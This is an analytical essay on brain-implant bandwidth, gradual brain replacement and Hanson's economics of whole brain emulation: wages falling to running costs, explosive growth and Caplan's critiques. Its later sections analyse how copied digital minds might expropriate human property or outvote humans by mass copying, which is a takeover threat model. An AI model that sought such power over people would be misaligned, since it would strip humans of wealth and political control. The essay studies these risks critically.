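Bostrom gave the classic objection to brain implants for healthy people in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Brain surgery can cause infection and bleeding, and healthy people can already get most of the benefits of an implant from devices outside the body. A screen can send information through the eyes at close to 10 million bits per second, and the visual cortex is very good at finding meaning in it. Sending more data directly to the brain would not help much unless the brain could make sense of it faster.

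Zheng and Meister tried to measure how fast people process information. They count only the differences that matter to a task, such as which key a typist presses, but not how hard. A skilled typist produces about 10 bits per second by this measure, while the eye's light-sensitive cells take in more than a billion bits per second.

Slow fingers don't explain the gap. Competitors who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded first study it, then solve it from memory. A cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, and one record-holder took 5.5 seconds to memorise the one in front of him:

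65 bits ÷ 5.5 seconds ≈ 12 bits per second.

A champion at memorising packs of cards took in about 18 bits per second. Zheng and Meister's table gives 39 for speech and up to 50 for recognising objects, so "about 10" is a rough figure for a range of about 5 to 50. Even the top of that range is far below a megabit per second. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, and suggest that he could use a telephone instead.

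Suppose a consultant takes an hour to write a 1,000-word memo. At 120 words per minute, typing accounts for 8.3 minutes and thinking for the other 51.7. With a link k times faster than her fingers, the memo takes

T = 51.7 + 8.3/k minutes.

A link 10 times faster would cut the consultant's hour on the memo to 52.5 minutes, and one 100,000 times faster would cut it to 51.7, so even a perfect link would make her only 1.16 times as fast. A paralysed consultant who types at 22 words per minute would need 97 minutes for the same memo, and a perfect link would make her almost twice as fast. An AI model that drafted the memo might save either of them more time than the link would, and the first consultant can already request a draft by keyboard.

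The example assumes that thinking takes the same time whatever link is used. Advocates of implants could challenge this, since all existing measurements come from people using their natural senses and bodies. Jiang doubts that a faster stream of thought exists inside the brain, but accepts that it might. Mammals' brains have grown several thousandfold over evolution while their main rhythms have stayed much the same, possibly because the brain has to stay synchronized with the body's muscles.

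Two neuroscientists, Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, object that the limit applies to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement, which uses most of the neurons in the central nervous system (summarised in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, 2026). If they are right, a high-bandwidth link could help someone control a complicated robot body smoothly, but it would do much less for a conversation with an AI.

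Matt Angle of Paradromics defends fast implants on other grounds. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he calculates that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits per second, even with only 14 groups of joints, 10 positions for each and 10 updates per second. Someone can tell a robot to play golf in a few bits, but misses the experience of playing. An implant also has to record in detail to extract a simple message, just as a speed camera needs a sharp photograph to read a short number plate.

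These are good reasons to build better implants for people who have lost movement or sight. They don't support Musk's case for merging, because Angle accepts that more sensory input is unlikely to speed up thinking. Musk's own idea that people are a source of purpose also weakens the case for more bandwidth. A goal takes few bits to express, and a faster link wouldn't speed up the reading and judgement needed to check whether an AI has pursued it properly.

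Implants might still save some effort by picking up signals that people don't deliberately send. A system that detected a shift in the user's attention, or the brain's reaction to a mistake, could correct itself before the user said anything. Jiang expects real gains from this kind of prediction. But the more a system reads, the more it has to check with the user which thoughts they want to express or act on, and checking takes time.

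The bandwidth objection mostly doesn't apply to Kurzweil's version, because the artificial cortex would do some of the thinking itself. But it would have to exchange raw signals with a huge number of neurons, and nobody yet knows how to write signals into the brain in that way. The more thinking the artificial cortex did, the closer the person would come to having a partly replaced brain.

### Replacing the brain piece by piece

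Moravec's procedure, which would replace a brain one clump of neurons at a time, would turn a hybrid into an upload. A human brain has about 860 million clumps of roughly 100 neurons each. Replacing one clump per second would take 27 years. Finishing in a day would take about 10,000 replacements per second, so machines would have to work throughout the brain at once.

The connections would be harder still. Imagine a patient halfway through, with one hemisphere replaced. The corpus callosum, which links the hemispheres, has about 200 million axons that carry signals in both directions. The surgeon would have to read from or write to every one of them. At one electrode per axon, that is as many electrodes as 195,000 Neuralink implants have. With three pulses per second in each axon and about 2 bits per pulse, the traffic would be

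2 × 10^8 × 3 × 2 = 1.2 × 10^9 bits per second.

Replacing part of the brain with a machine is a much better reason to build high-bandwidth interfaces than talking to AI. Ten bits per second may be enough for a person to direct a computer, but half a brain needs over a gigabit per second to work with the other half. An interface for replacing part of the brain would also have to detect and release hormones and other signalling chemicals, which electrodes cannot do.

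Each clump would need a model as accurate as those in any emulation, including the rules by which its connections change. Switching between the model and the real tissue, as Moravec's patient does, could reveal an obvious fault. It would not show whether the model would learn badly over the following month, and by then the surgeon would have removed the original tissue. The models would also have to run in real time from the start, with a connection to the patient fast enough to keep up with the remaining neurons. A complete set would need the same hardware as a scanned emulation.

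Partial replacement is more plausible, and simple forms of it exist. PRIMA does the work of dead light-sensitive cells in the eye, and cochlear implants do the same for damaged cells in the ear. Both work at the edge of the nervous system, where engineers know what the incoming signals represent. Deeper in the brain, the closest experiment to partial replacement involved the hippocampus, which helps form memories. In 2018, researchers at Wake Forest University and the University of Southern California recorded activity in one part of the hippocampus in people with epilepsy, used a model to predict how the next part should respond, and stimulated that part to match. The patients' memory scores rose by about 35%.

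The hippocampus stayed in place throughout that experiment, so the model supplemented the tissue rather than replacing it. A device that could replace a hippocampus after a stroke would be a large step towards Moravec's procedure, and there might be a medical market for it. But its developers would have no medical reason to go on replacing healthy tissue, so the patient would remain a hybrid.

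## What copying minds does to wages and economic growth

The owner of an emulation can add workers by copying it, which isn't possible with a person who has an implant. Hanson has argued since 1994 that such copying would push wages down to roughly the cost of running the hardware. He also expects the economy to grow faster than it ever has. The two claims rest on different evidence, and one of his main critics accepts the wage claim but calls the growth claim crazy.

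### Why wages would fall towards the running cost

Hanson begins with an emulated contract lawyer who has no strong feelings about whether copies of her exist. Someone offers to pay for a copy, which would start without her possessions but could earn a lawyer's fees at once. She agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, which depends on whether its income would cover some minimum. If fees are well above that minimum, the copy could even borrow the price of its hardware and repay the loan from its earnings.

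Each copy adds to the supply of contract lawyers, so fees fall a little. As long as fees stay above the minimum, another copy is worth making. A single emulated lawyer who agreed to copy themselves on these terms could supply the whole market, even if most others refused. Fees would fall to roughly the lowest income that any such lawyer would accept for a copy. There would be more contract lawyers than before, many of the original ones would be out of work, and a large share of those still practising would be copies of one person.

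A profession would not be safe just because none of its members had become an emulation. If wages there were high enough to repay the cost of training, an emulation could borrow money, learn the trade and then make copies that already knew it. Hanson described the resulting wage to Gizmodo as a sum of three costs, which in symbols is

w = c + T/n + m.

Here c is the running cost, T is the cost of training one emulation for the job, n is the number of trained copies, and m is the extra amount needed to get two productive emulations to compete for the work. Training that cost $10 million would add only $100 per copy if 100,000 copies shared it. Hanson (2016) estimates in *The Age of Em* that once 1,000 scanned people compete for jobs and engineers have found 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds, almost all wages will be within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities.

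The argument holds only if lineages compete with one another. If one lineage were much better than the rest at some job, it could limit its own numbers and keep its price high, much as software companies charge far more than it costs to make a copy. Governments could also restrict copying, though Hanson expects anything short of strict worldwide enforcement to create a black market. Early emulations would also have crude bodies or none, and they would have to learn most of each job from human colleagues. A thousand copies of one lawyer would all tend to miss the same things. These problems would slow the fall in wages but not stop it.

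Bryan Caplan, Hanson's fellow economist at George Mason University, agrees on Econlib that wages would fall to subsistence if intelligent machines became cheap, near-perfect substitutes for people. Subsistence for an emulation means hardware, energy and cooling. If those cost less than food and housing, no human could live on the going wage. By Hanson's reasoning, wages would fall just as low whether emulations were free, in debt or owned, though their status would affect who received the pay.

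### When an emulation would become cheaper than a person

None of this happens until the running cost falls below what people charge. The earlier estimate of $40,000 an hour is 200 times the cost of an expert who charges $200. If c is the cost per hour of clock time, s the emulation's speed relative to a human, and w the human's hourly rate, the number of times the cost must halve is

log₂(c ÷ (s × w)) = log₂(40,000 ÷ (1 × 200)) ≈ 7.6.

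If costs halve every two years, that takes 15.3 years, or until early 2042. If emulations run at five times human speed on the same chips, the cost has to halve only 5.3 times, which brings the date forward by almost five years.

| Time for costs to halve | Years to break even at human speed | Years at five times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 7.6 | 5.3 |
| 2 years | 15.3 | 10.6 |
| 4 years | 30.6 | 21.3 |

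Hanson uses the two-year figure for computers in his growth model. It may be too fast for emulations, because they mainly need memory, which improves more slowly than processors.

Highly paid workers would face competition first. The emulation costs 1,600 times as much as a worker who costs $25 an hour. If its cost halves every two years, it would match that worker's after 21 years, six years later than it would match the expert's. An emulation that ran around the clock but worked only half the time would cost twice as much per working hour, which would add another two years. Hanson's solution is the "spur", a copy made at the start of a workday that ends or retires at the end of it. He thinks spurs would cut costs by a factor of two or three, though whatever a spur learned would be lost.

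The effect on wages therefore depends on when emulation arrives. If costs halve every two years and the first human emulation appears in 2048, roughly the date Schons considers optimistic, it will cost about $20 an hour to run and could undercut most professionals immediately. If an AGI gets the technology working by 2032, an emulation will still cost $5,000 an hour and will threaten hardly anyone's pay.

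### A growth model with machines that can replace workers

Cheap labour would also let the economy produce much more. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, estimates how much more by adding intelligent machines to a standard growth model. Output per year is

Y = A L^α K^β M^γ, where L = H + U.

A is the general level of technology, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, including factories and education. L is labour, which consists of human work H and the work U of machines intelligent enough to replace a person. The exponents measure how much output responds to each input, so a 1% rise in L raises output by about α%.

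Ordinary computers complement human labour in this model, because adding more of them makes each worker more productive and raises wages. Machine workers substitute for human labour. Whether anyone builds them depends on their price. Suppose the hardware that replaces one worker costs P, investors want interest at rate i, and computer prices fall at rate d. The hardware has to earn enough each year to pay the interest and make up for its own loss of value, so investors build machine workers only when

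human wage ≥ (i + d) × P.

While wages are below (i + d) × P, U is zero and wages rise with output per person, as they have for the past two centuries. Once wages reach that level, investors keep adding machine workers, and competition from them holds wages there. From then on, wages fall as fast as computer prices do.

Writing g for the yearly growth rates of output, technology and the human population, the model gives

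g_Y = (g_A + α̃ g_H + γ̃ d) ÷ (1 − β − γ̃).

Before the switch, α̃ and γ̃ are simply α and γ. Afterwards human labour no longer limits output, so α̃ is zero and γ̃ is α + γ. Hanson sets α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02, with technology improving by 1% a year and the population growing by 1.5%. Computer prices halve every two years, which makes d about 0.347. The growth rates are

before: (0.01 + 0.25 × 0.015 + 0.02 × 0.347) ÷ 0.48 ≈ 4.3% a year

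after: (0.01 + 0.27 × 0.347) ÷ 0.23 ≈ 45% a year.

In the model, the economy's doubling time drops from 16 years to 18 months, and nearly all the acceleration comes from the rapidly falling price of computers. If prices halved every four years instead, growth would be about 25% a year. If they stopped falling, it would be 4.3%, the same as before the machines arrived.

Jobs that only humans can do would slow growth somewhat. If some customers insisted on human service, and human labour kept a share of 0.05, the doubling time would be 27 months, and wages in those jobs would rise with the economy. Hanson also models machines taking over jobs gradually, starting with those where people have the smallest advantage. Suppose the human advantage is three times as large in the job at the 75th percentile as in the one at the 25th. Machines could then go from doing a quarter of all jobs to three quarters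 in four years, if output per person grew by 22% a year. The same equations imply that human wages would fall by a quarter over those four years, even as output more than doubled.

Emulations could make the change more abrupt. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson compares the tasks machines do best to an ocean that rises as machines improve. For most of history the water has risen up a slope, and the gains from cheaper machine work have outweighed the losses. Mass-produced cars, for example, put saddle makers out of work but raised the pay of machinists and car designers. Emulations would have roughly human abilities at almost everything, so their arrival would be more like the water reaching a wide plateau. A small further improvement would then make machines the best at a huge range of tasks.

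Other economists have built models with even faster growth. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* summarises a report in which capital that can do the work of people produces more output, which pays for more capital. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that such results are very sensitive to the returns to capital. If returns diminish even slightly, growth eventually settles down, and if they increase slightly, output accelerates towards infinity.

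Hanson's main model avoids the knife edge because it has diminishing returns and takes technological progress as given. But when he lets technology improve with experience, the results become extremely sensitive to the human share. Lowering that share from 0.25 to 0.241 shortens the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 there is no steady growth rate. Economists cannot measure these shares precisely enough to tell which outcome to expect.

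### From 18 months to one month

*The Age of Em* describes an economy that doubles every month. Emulations crowd into a few hot, dense cities and do nearly all the work, often for 12 hours of each day they experience. Most wages go to the 1,000 most productive lineages, whose members are about as exceptional as today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic champions. Hanson expects the era to last only a year or two by the calendar. An emulation running at the book's usual speed, 1,000 times that of a human, would experience a month as 83 years, so growth would seem slower to it than it does to people now.

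In a 2016 review for Econlib, Caplan asks why employers wouldn't copy the most robot-like people they could find, humble workaholics who never complain. He thinks employers could also treat the copies as slaves and motivate them with threats. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, published on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replies that threats of pain work mainly for routine physical labour, and that the few hundred most productive people alive today are a better guide to what emulations would be like. The dispute matters less for wages than it seems, because if competition has already pushed pay close to the cost of running an emulation, an owner who refuses to pay saves very little.

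Hanson supports the monthly doubling with two estimates that don't come from his growth model. One is based on how quickly factories could reproduce themselves. Some 3D printers can print about half of their own parts in three days. If the other half took equally long, a printer could copy itself in about a week, and if it took ten times as long, in about five weeks. But the parts these printers can't make include motors and electronics, and an emulation economy would depend on the most advanced electronics, including chips from factories that currently take years to build.

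The other estimate extrapolates from earlier jumps in the growth rate:

| Era | Time for the economy to double | Increase in speed over the previous era |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | About 250,000 years | |
| Farming | About 900 years | About 250 times |
| Industry | About 15 years | About 60 times |

The figures for hunters and farmers are largely based on population, because nobody recorded output. Hanson reasons that if the next jump is also 60- to 250-fold, the economy will double "in somewhere from a week to a month". His arithmetic seems to be off, since dividing a doubling time of fifteen years by 250 gives three weeks, and dividing it by 60 gives three months. Doubling in a week would need a nearly 800-fold jump. The one-month doubling time he uses in the book is still within the corrected range.

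Two jumps are very little to extrapolate from, and Hanson's own ranges have varied a lot. In a June 1998 message, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, he put the next doubling time between one month and four years. In *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (1998), he says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* points out that the same record could reflect continuous acceleration rather than separate eras, and that growth in the farming era may have been fairly chaotic. The pattern also doesn't show what would cause the next jump. Hanson's candidate is emulation, because labour accounts for about two thirds of income in rich countries, so a cheap substitute for it would affect every industry.

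### Could an economy double that fast?

Caplan calls the monthly doubling Hanson's "single craziest claim". He argues that hundreds of bottlenecks would slow growth, including zoning rules, other regulations, natural resources and any crucial task that emulations did badly and humans had to do at human speed. He would be amazed if emulations even doubled the world's growth rate, and says the economy will never double in a year, let alone a month.

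Hanson replied that someone could have used the same argument to rule out the farming and industrial revolutions. Bottlenecks probably delayed both, he said, but people eventually overcame them, and his book describes what happens after the bottlenecks are overcome. Cities and countries would have a strong incentive to remove the obstacles, because one that did might quickly dominate the world. Caplan answered on Econlib that monthly doubling would require overcoming an accelerating series of bottlenecks, since bigger and faster changes meet more obstacles. He put the chance of such growth at one in a million at most, even if emulations arrive, and predicted that at least 95% of economists who study growth empirically would agree with him.

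In *Caplan Debate Status* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson says that Caplan seems to accept what the standard models predict when factories can make substitutes for workers. Caplan objects that nobody designed those models for such a situation. That is a fair criticism of both the 45% figure and the monthly one, but it justifies uncertainty rather than odds of a million to one. Caplan's claim that growth could hardly double looks too strong. China's economy grew at about 10% a year for three decades, roughly three times the world average, despite heavy regulation and scarce resources, though it was partly catching up with technology that other countries already had.

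The limits on physical production are a better argument against doubling every month. Output that doubles monthly grows 4,096-fold in a year. The AI hardware forecast used earlier, from 40 million H100-equivalents to 100 million in a year, implies a doubling time of about nine months, and that is for one industry, which can draw money, workers and electricity from all the others. Energy would soon run short too. People use about 20 terawatts of power, and about 174,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth. If energy use grew in step with output, it would exceed that after 13 or 14 doublings, or just over a year at one doubling a month. More efficient computers would postpone the limit, and Hanson's era is so short that it might end at about that point anyway, but no economy could keep up this pace for long on one planet.

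Bill Woolsey, a commenter on Caplan's review, asked what all these emulations would produce, and for whom. Hanson answered that a subsistence economy mostly produces what its members need to subsist, which for emulations means computers, energy, cooling, buildings and communications. Much of the growth would therefore be hardware for more emulations, and a thousandfold increase in such output would not make anyone's life a thousand times better.

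If machines did most of the work and hardware kept getting cheaper, the economy could plausibly double every year or two. Hanson's argument that it could double in a month depends on factories that can copy themselves, including their chips, in weeks, and nobody has built anything close to that.

### Whether AI would take the jobs first

Hanson's scenario also needs emulations to be the cheapest substitute for human workers. *The Age of Em* assumes that when they arrive, other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human abilities. In a 2017 talk, Hanson said he had asked experienced AI researchers how far their fields had come in 20 years. They typically said 5% to 10% of the way to human level, with no acceleration, which implies that the rest would take another two to four centuries. Bayesian Investor's *AGI Timelines* (2016) called the assumption of slow AI progress one of the book's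 most important and reported a complaint by the blogger Scott Alexander that Hanson preferred his informal survey to more rigorous ones. AI has since advanced much faster than the survey implied, and most forecasters now expect AGI to arrive before emulations.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, the 2026 memo behind the $40,000-an-hour estimate, concludes that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI for cognitive work. The 20,000 chips that run one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, at 8 to 16 chips each. An AI model can write a 2,000-word document for a few cents. An emulation that took three hours to write the same document would cost $120,000, over a million times more. The comparison is rough, by the memo's own account, and it doesn't measure the quality of the documents. But even a much better document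 would rarely justify such a large difference in price.

Cheaper chips would not help emulations catch up, because they would make AI cheaper too. Economists often point out that workers who are worse at everything can still find jobs by specialising in what they are least bad at. This helps humans, since nobody can convert a human brain into an AI server. An emulation, however, runs on chips that could run AI instead. If a chip running AI earns r dollars an hour, an emulation that occupies N chips must earn at least

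N × r

dollars an hour, or the owner will make more by replacing it. The emulation could pass the break-even point against human experts in 2042 and still lose its hardware to a more profitable AI.

Only a smaller emulation would close the gap. At 15 chips, the size implied by Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power, an emulation would need about as much hardware as one copy of an AI model today. At $30 an hour, the three-hour document would cost $90, still at least 1,000 times as much as the AI's version. The memo predicts that AI would stay ahead even then. The brain evolved within the limits of slow biological parts, and much of what it does, such as controlling the body, is irrelevant to office work. A distilled emulation that faithfully reproduced a person's thinking would probably inherit some of that waste. Engineers could remove it, but the more they removed, the more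 the result would resemble an ordinary AI.

These are the memo author's untested judgements. They would be wrong if AI stalled below human level in some important kind of work, or if governments restricted AI but not emulations. Some customers might also pay for a particular person. A family firm might want its founder's judgement after her death, for example. Few customers would pay $40,000 an hour for this, but many might pay $30.

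Hanson has continued to present the emulation scenario, including in *The Age of EM*, a 2026 talk for the Foresight Institute, but his growth forecast does not require it. In a later post quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he expects a transition lasting about a decade, after which the economy may double every few months or faster. He writes that the most likely cause is AI, perhaps as emulations but "perhaps also in more alien forms". His growth model also covers both, since U can be any machine that does a person's job.

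The wage argument also applies to AI. A company can copy a capable AI model as easily as an emulated lawyer, and will keep adding copies while they earn more than they cost to run. If AGI comes first and is as cheap as the memo predicts, human lawyers' fees will already have fallen towards the running cost of AI by the time anyone emulates a lawyer. The emulated lawyer would have to compete at those prices.

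## Who would own the wealth and hold the votes

If wages fall close to the cost of running a copied worker, that worker can save almost nothing, and wealth depends mainly on what people already own. Hanson expects biological humans to start out owning nearly everything and to live on their investments. They would keep their share of the wealth only if those investments grew as fast as the economy and the much larger population of copies did not change the property laws.

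### Who collects a copy's wage

Hanson's wage formula, w = c + T/n + m, also shows who gets each part of the wage. The running cost c goes to the owners of the chips, buildings and power supply. T/n repays whoever financed the training. The margin m goes to the emulation, or to a company if the law lets companies own scans.

If an early emulation cost $40,000 an hour to run, nearly all of its pay would go to computing costs (c). That would not necessarily make chip owners rich, because high rents would encourage others to build more chips. Lasting profits go to people who own something that competitors can't quickly reproduce, such as a chip factory, a site with cheap power or the scan of an unusually productive person. A profit of one dollar an hour on each of a million copies of such a scan, running around the clock, comes to about $8.8 billion a year. A lineage might divide that among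 a million members, while a company could pay it to a few shareholders.

Owners of capital would also take a larger share of total income. In Hanson's growth model, labour earns a quarter of output, and after machine workers arrive, nearly all of that quarter goes to the machines' owners. *Capital in the 22nd Century* explains that capital's share normally stays down because each piece of equipment earns less, and wages rise, when equipment accumulates faster than the workforce grows. A worker with two hands, for example, gets little use from a third hammer. Emulation hardware weakens this effect because an owner who buys more of it also gets more workers.

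### The first people scanned and their lineages

The first few people scanned could gain a long lead. Hanson argued in 1994 that this would happen if scanning cost far more than copying, or if hardware was cheap enough to run the earliest uploads very fast. By the time rivals arrived, the early uploads would have more experience, lower costs and a proven record. Billions of copies of a few dozen people might then fill almost every job. He concluded that delaying the technology would worsen inequality, because cheaper hardware would give the first uploads a bigger initial advantage.

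His later projection, in *The Future of Inequality*, is less extreme. He expects trillions of emulations or more, most of them from a few hundred lineages, with probably no lineage above a third of the total. He compares occupations to product categories. In data on 1,171 brands of food and sporting goods, a few firms held most of the sales in most categories, and the largest share was 75%. He also thinks people may prefer to deal with a few hundred personalities they know well. Data on consumer brands is weak evidence about emulations, and he gives no calculation for the one-third ceiling. But he also argues that early adopters have gained less from each successive economic transition, partly because information now spreads more easily, and this is a reason to doubt the 1994 figure of a few dozen people.

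A lineage that was reluctant to copy itself would also end up with a smaller share of both wealth and population. One that copied itself just for companionship would have more members for a while, but they would be poor, and Hanson expects it to fall behind in the long run. He thinks the most successful lineages would treat a copy as an investment and compare its return with that of new skills or other assets.

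If the first emulation were generic, as Schons expects, none of this would enrich a particular person. The company or public agency that pooled the brain data would have the early lead. Most experts surveyed by Caviola and Saad expected companies to produce more digital minds than governments or universities in the first decade, but they had been asked to assume that the first digital mind was an AI system.

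### Could human investors keep their share?

Hanson's case for human prosperity depends on most people owning a similar mix of assets, including shares in firms that lend to emulations. If emulations spend much of their wages repaying those loans, most people's investment income could rise by more than their wages fall. They could stop working and still get richer. People could sell fractions of their future wages for shares in a mutual fund while those wages were worth something. Hanson admits that many might not diversify, especially where tax laws encourage them to put most of their savings into a house. They might later demand that politicians fix the mistake.

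Caplan's slogan for this future was "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", meaning plenty for humans and subsistence for machines. ThinkProgress' *Bryan Caplan's Case For Socialism* replied that it would be plenty for capital and subsistence for labour. A human with no land, shares or machines has only labour to sell, so humans could become very rich as a group while many of them had no income.

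Governments could close the gap with taxes. Hanson preferred taxing uploads and copies to banning them, though he noted that such a tax, measured per copy, would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* says governments could pay everyone an income from AI-derived wealth, but considers radical redistribution unlikely. It expects people without money to lose influence once states and companies no longer need their work, which could entrench existing inequalities.

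People who do own shares could still fall behind. Suppose a saver's wealth grows 1.9 times whenever the economy doubles. After k doublings, her share of the economy, relative to where it started, is

(1.9 ÷ 2)^k = 0.95^k.

That is 54% after 12 doublings and 29% after 24. After 12 doublings she has about 2,200 times her original wealth, but the economy has grown 4,096-fold. If land prices have kept pace with the economy, she can afford only 54% as much land as before.

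How quickly a saver's share of total wealth shrinks depends on the cause. If the cause is her own spending, she loses less with each doubling of the economy when growth is faster, because she spends on food and rent at the same yearly rate however fast the economy grows. Suppose her investments grow as fast as the economy but she spends 4% of her wealth each year. If the economy doubles every month, 12 doublings take one year and she keeps 96% of her share. If each doubling takes 18 months, as in Hanson's growth model, 12 doublings take 18 years and she keeps only 48%.

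An investor who misses the best investments loses something at every doubling, however quickly the doublings come. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) points out that no fund can buy a share of every start-up, even within Silicon Valley, and that outsiders usually invest through a chain of middlemen who each take a cut. Firms in fast-growing industries can often expand without much outside money, so their founders have little reason to sell shares. This problem may be smaller for emulation firms, because they would have to pay for the expensive hardware their workers run on. A human who owned chips would collect rent even from a company that refused to sell her shares.

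Humans would also find it easier than fast emulations to wait for returns on their savings. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would experience a thousand years while waiting for a year's interest. Hanson expects this to discourage fast emulations from saving, unless interest rates rise to match their speed. If rates did rise that much, he thinks slower people would find saving far more rewarding than they do now. A human whose wealth multiplied by 2.1 each time total wealth doubled would have 1.8 times her original share after 12 doublings.

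### Would emulations take human property?

Humans would lose their investment returns if emulations seized the investments. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson calls it "a reasonable hope" that humans would become the retirees of the new economy. Workers today don't kill retirees and take their savings, partly because that would endanger the legal and financial system workers also rely on, and partly because they know and care about retirees. Emulations would have savings and contracts too, and some would be retired.

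Hanson used a similar argument about short people in his 1994 essay. They could in theory band together and kill everyone tall. He argued that they don't because another group might be attacked next and because some of their close friends are tall. He thought violence was more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations, or slaves and their owners. Hanson therefore wants emulations to live, work, lend and trade among humans, and warns against treating them as property or taxing them especially heavily. Avoiding such heavy taxes would limit how much his own proposed tax on copies could raise.

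Fear of setting a precedent gives less protection when the victims are easy to tell apart from everyone else. French revolutionaries confiscated land from the Church and from nobles who had fled, and sold it to buyers who expected to keep it. *How much of their original capital did the French nobility retain* discusses this history because its author expects AI to make capital far more valuable, which would benefit investors only if they kept theirs. Emulations could likewise pass a law confiscating only biological humans' property.

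Caplan's objection, in *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, is about speed. If each generation of emulations has a probability p of expropriating humans, the chance that it happens within N generations is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

He sets p at 0.5% and gets a risk of about 40% per human year, which implies roughly 100 emulation generations a year. That is too many for Hanson's usual speed of 1,000 times human speed, at which a year contains about 33 generations of 30 years each and the risk is 15%. Over a human generation of 30 years, N equals the speed-up, so a thousandfold speed-up gives 1,000 emulation generations.

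| Risk per emulation generation | Two years at 1,000 times human speed | One human generation at 5 times | One human generation at 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6% | 0.5% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 28% | 2.5% | 99% |
| 10% | Over 99% | 41% | Over 99% |

The top row is optimistic. A risk of 0.1% per generation means one expropriation every 30,000 years, which is longer than people have been farming, and no property system has gone that long without one. A risk of 10%, or one expropriation every 300 years, is closer to the historical norm, and at that rate even emulations running at five times human speed would be a serious threat.

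Bostrom and Shulman argue in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023) that if wars, revolutions and expropriations kept their historical frequency but happened on the faster timescale of digital minds, a person would have to survive an implausible number of them in a normal lifespan. They conclude that humans would need extremely stable institutions, which might be staffed by exact copies of minds committed to enforcing a constitution.

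Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that he had expressed a hope without guaranteeing it. He expects the emulation era to last a year or two of calendar time and says little about what follows, so the two-year column fits his scenario best. Caplan responded on Econlib that his argument implies humans would probably be wiped out within a year, but his own 40% figure doesn't support a claim that strong.

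The disagreement is over whether the risk of revolt builds up over the time emulations experience or over calendar time. Plots and grievances develop through thought and conversation, which would be faster among emulations. Caplan also expects human-like emulations to form a separate identity within a few of their own generations, while humans hold most of the wealth and contribute nothing. But capturing a power station takes physical time, however fast the attackers think. Spurs, the temporary copies that restart from the same saved state each workday, would also not build up a rebellious culture over generations. The formula treats every emulation generation as a new chance of revolt, so it probably overstates the danger in a workforce made up largely of spurs.

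In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Caplan predicts that employers would choose robot-like people to copy and that humans would stay in charge of these docile workers, so he doesn't expect the revolt. He means his arithmetic as a warning about emulations as independent-minded as the people Hanson describes.

### What copying does to one person, one vote

If emulations could vote, they could take power without rebelling. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) note in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that digital minds with equal political rights could soon form an enormous majority and control welfare payments and the property system. A rich person could also make enough copies of an emulation to win an election.

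The hardware for this is a long way off. Outvoting a country of 10 million voters, at 20,000 chips per copy, would take

10^7 × 20,000 = 2 × 10^11 H100-equivalents.

*AI 2027* forecasts 10^8 chips for the whole world at the end of 2027, so the copies would need about 2,000 times the world's AI hardware. Reaching that would take 11 doublings. That is a little over nine years at the scenario's forecast growth of about 2.25 times a year, or 22 years if each doubling takes two years. Fewer copies could decide a close election. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000, and that many copies would need 11 million chips.

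A badly written law would let copies vote with much less hardware. The calculation assumes that all the copies run at once, but a copy that only has to vote could run for five minutes and then be replaced by the next. Ignoring loading time, the hardware forecast for 2027 could run 1.4 million copies a day this way, or 10 million in a week, at a cost of about $33 billion. To prevent this, a country that gave copies the vote would need to require something like continuous residence. Even then, smaller emulations would be a problem. If a distilled copy ran on 15 chips and still counted as a person, running 10 million of them at once would take only 1.5 times the hardware forecast for 2027.

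To defend restrictions on copying, Shulman and Bostrom imagine humans who could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Some parents would create far more children than they could support, and governments would surely step in, perhaps by issuing a limited number of permits or requiring parents to post a bond large enough to cover the child's needs. If people could duplicate themselves as adults, a constitution might require the original to share one vote with all the copies.

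Vote-sharing removes the incentive to copy for political gain, since someone who makes 999 copies leaves each with a thousandth of a vote. But if 300 lineages did nearly all the work in the economy, they would have 300 votes against billions for humans, and even a copy that had lived its own life for decades would have almost no say. These copies would be much like the segregated class that Hanson considers most likely to revolt, so protecting human votes this way might put human property at greater risk. Hanson suggested in 1994 that large copy families could have their own representatives in legislatures, which might give them some influence without counting every copy.

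Permits and bonds limit the number of copies, so each copy could keep a full vote. A bond covering one year of an early emulation's running cost would be $350 million. If the running cost fell to $20 an hour, the bond would be about $175,000, and a billionaire could post bonds for thousands of copies. Permits avoid that problem only if nobody can buy them, and voters who already have power would presumably decide who gets them.

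Copying puts the same strain on welfare payments. If a government pays everyone an equal basic income and the number of recipients soars, the payment eventually falls below what a human needs to live, though it may still cover a digital mind's costs. If the government instead sends money where it does the most good, it may support a digital mind for a year with what would keep a human alive for a day. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* argues that Shulman and Bostrom blur two claims, that one digital mind could benefit more than a human from the same resources and that many ordinary digital minds could together outweigh humans. The criticism matters for their moral theory, but large numbers alone are enough to exhaust a welfare budget or win an election.

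"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" proposes a compromise in which digital minds receive 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%. It suggests that most humans might find this at least 90% as good as having everything, because the total would be astronomically large. If energy use kept pace with output, an economy limited to the sunlight reaching Earth could grow roughly 10,000-fold, and 0.01% of that is about what humanity produces now. The offer would therefore be generous only if the economy expanded into space or produced far more with the same energy.

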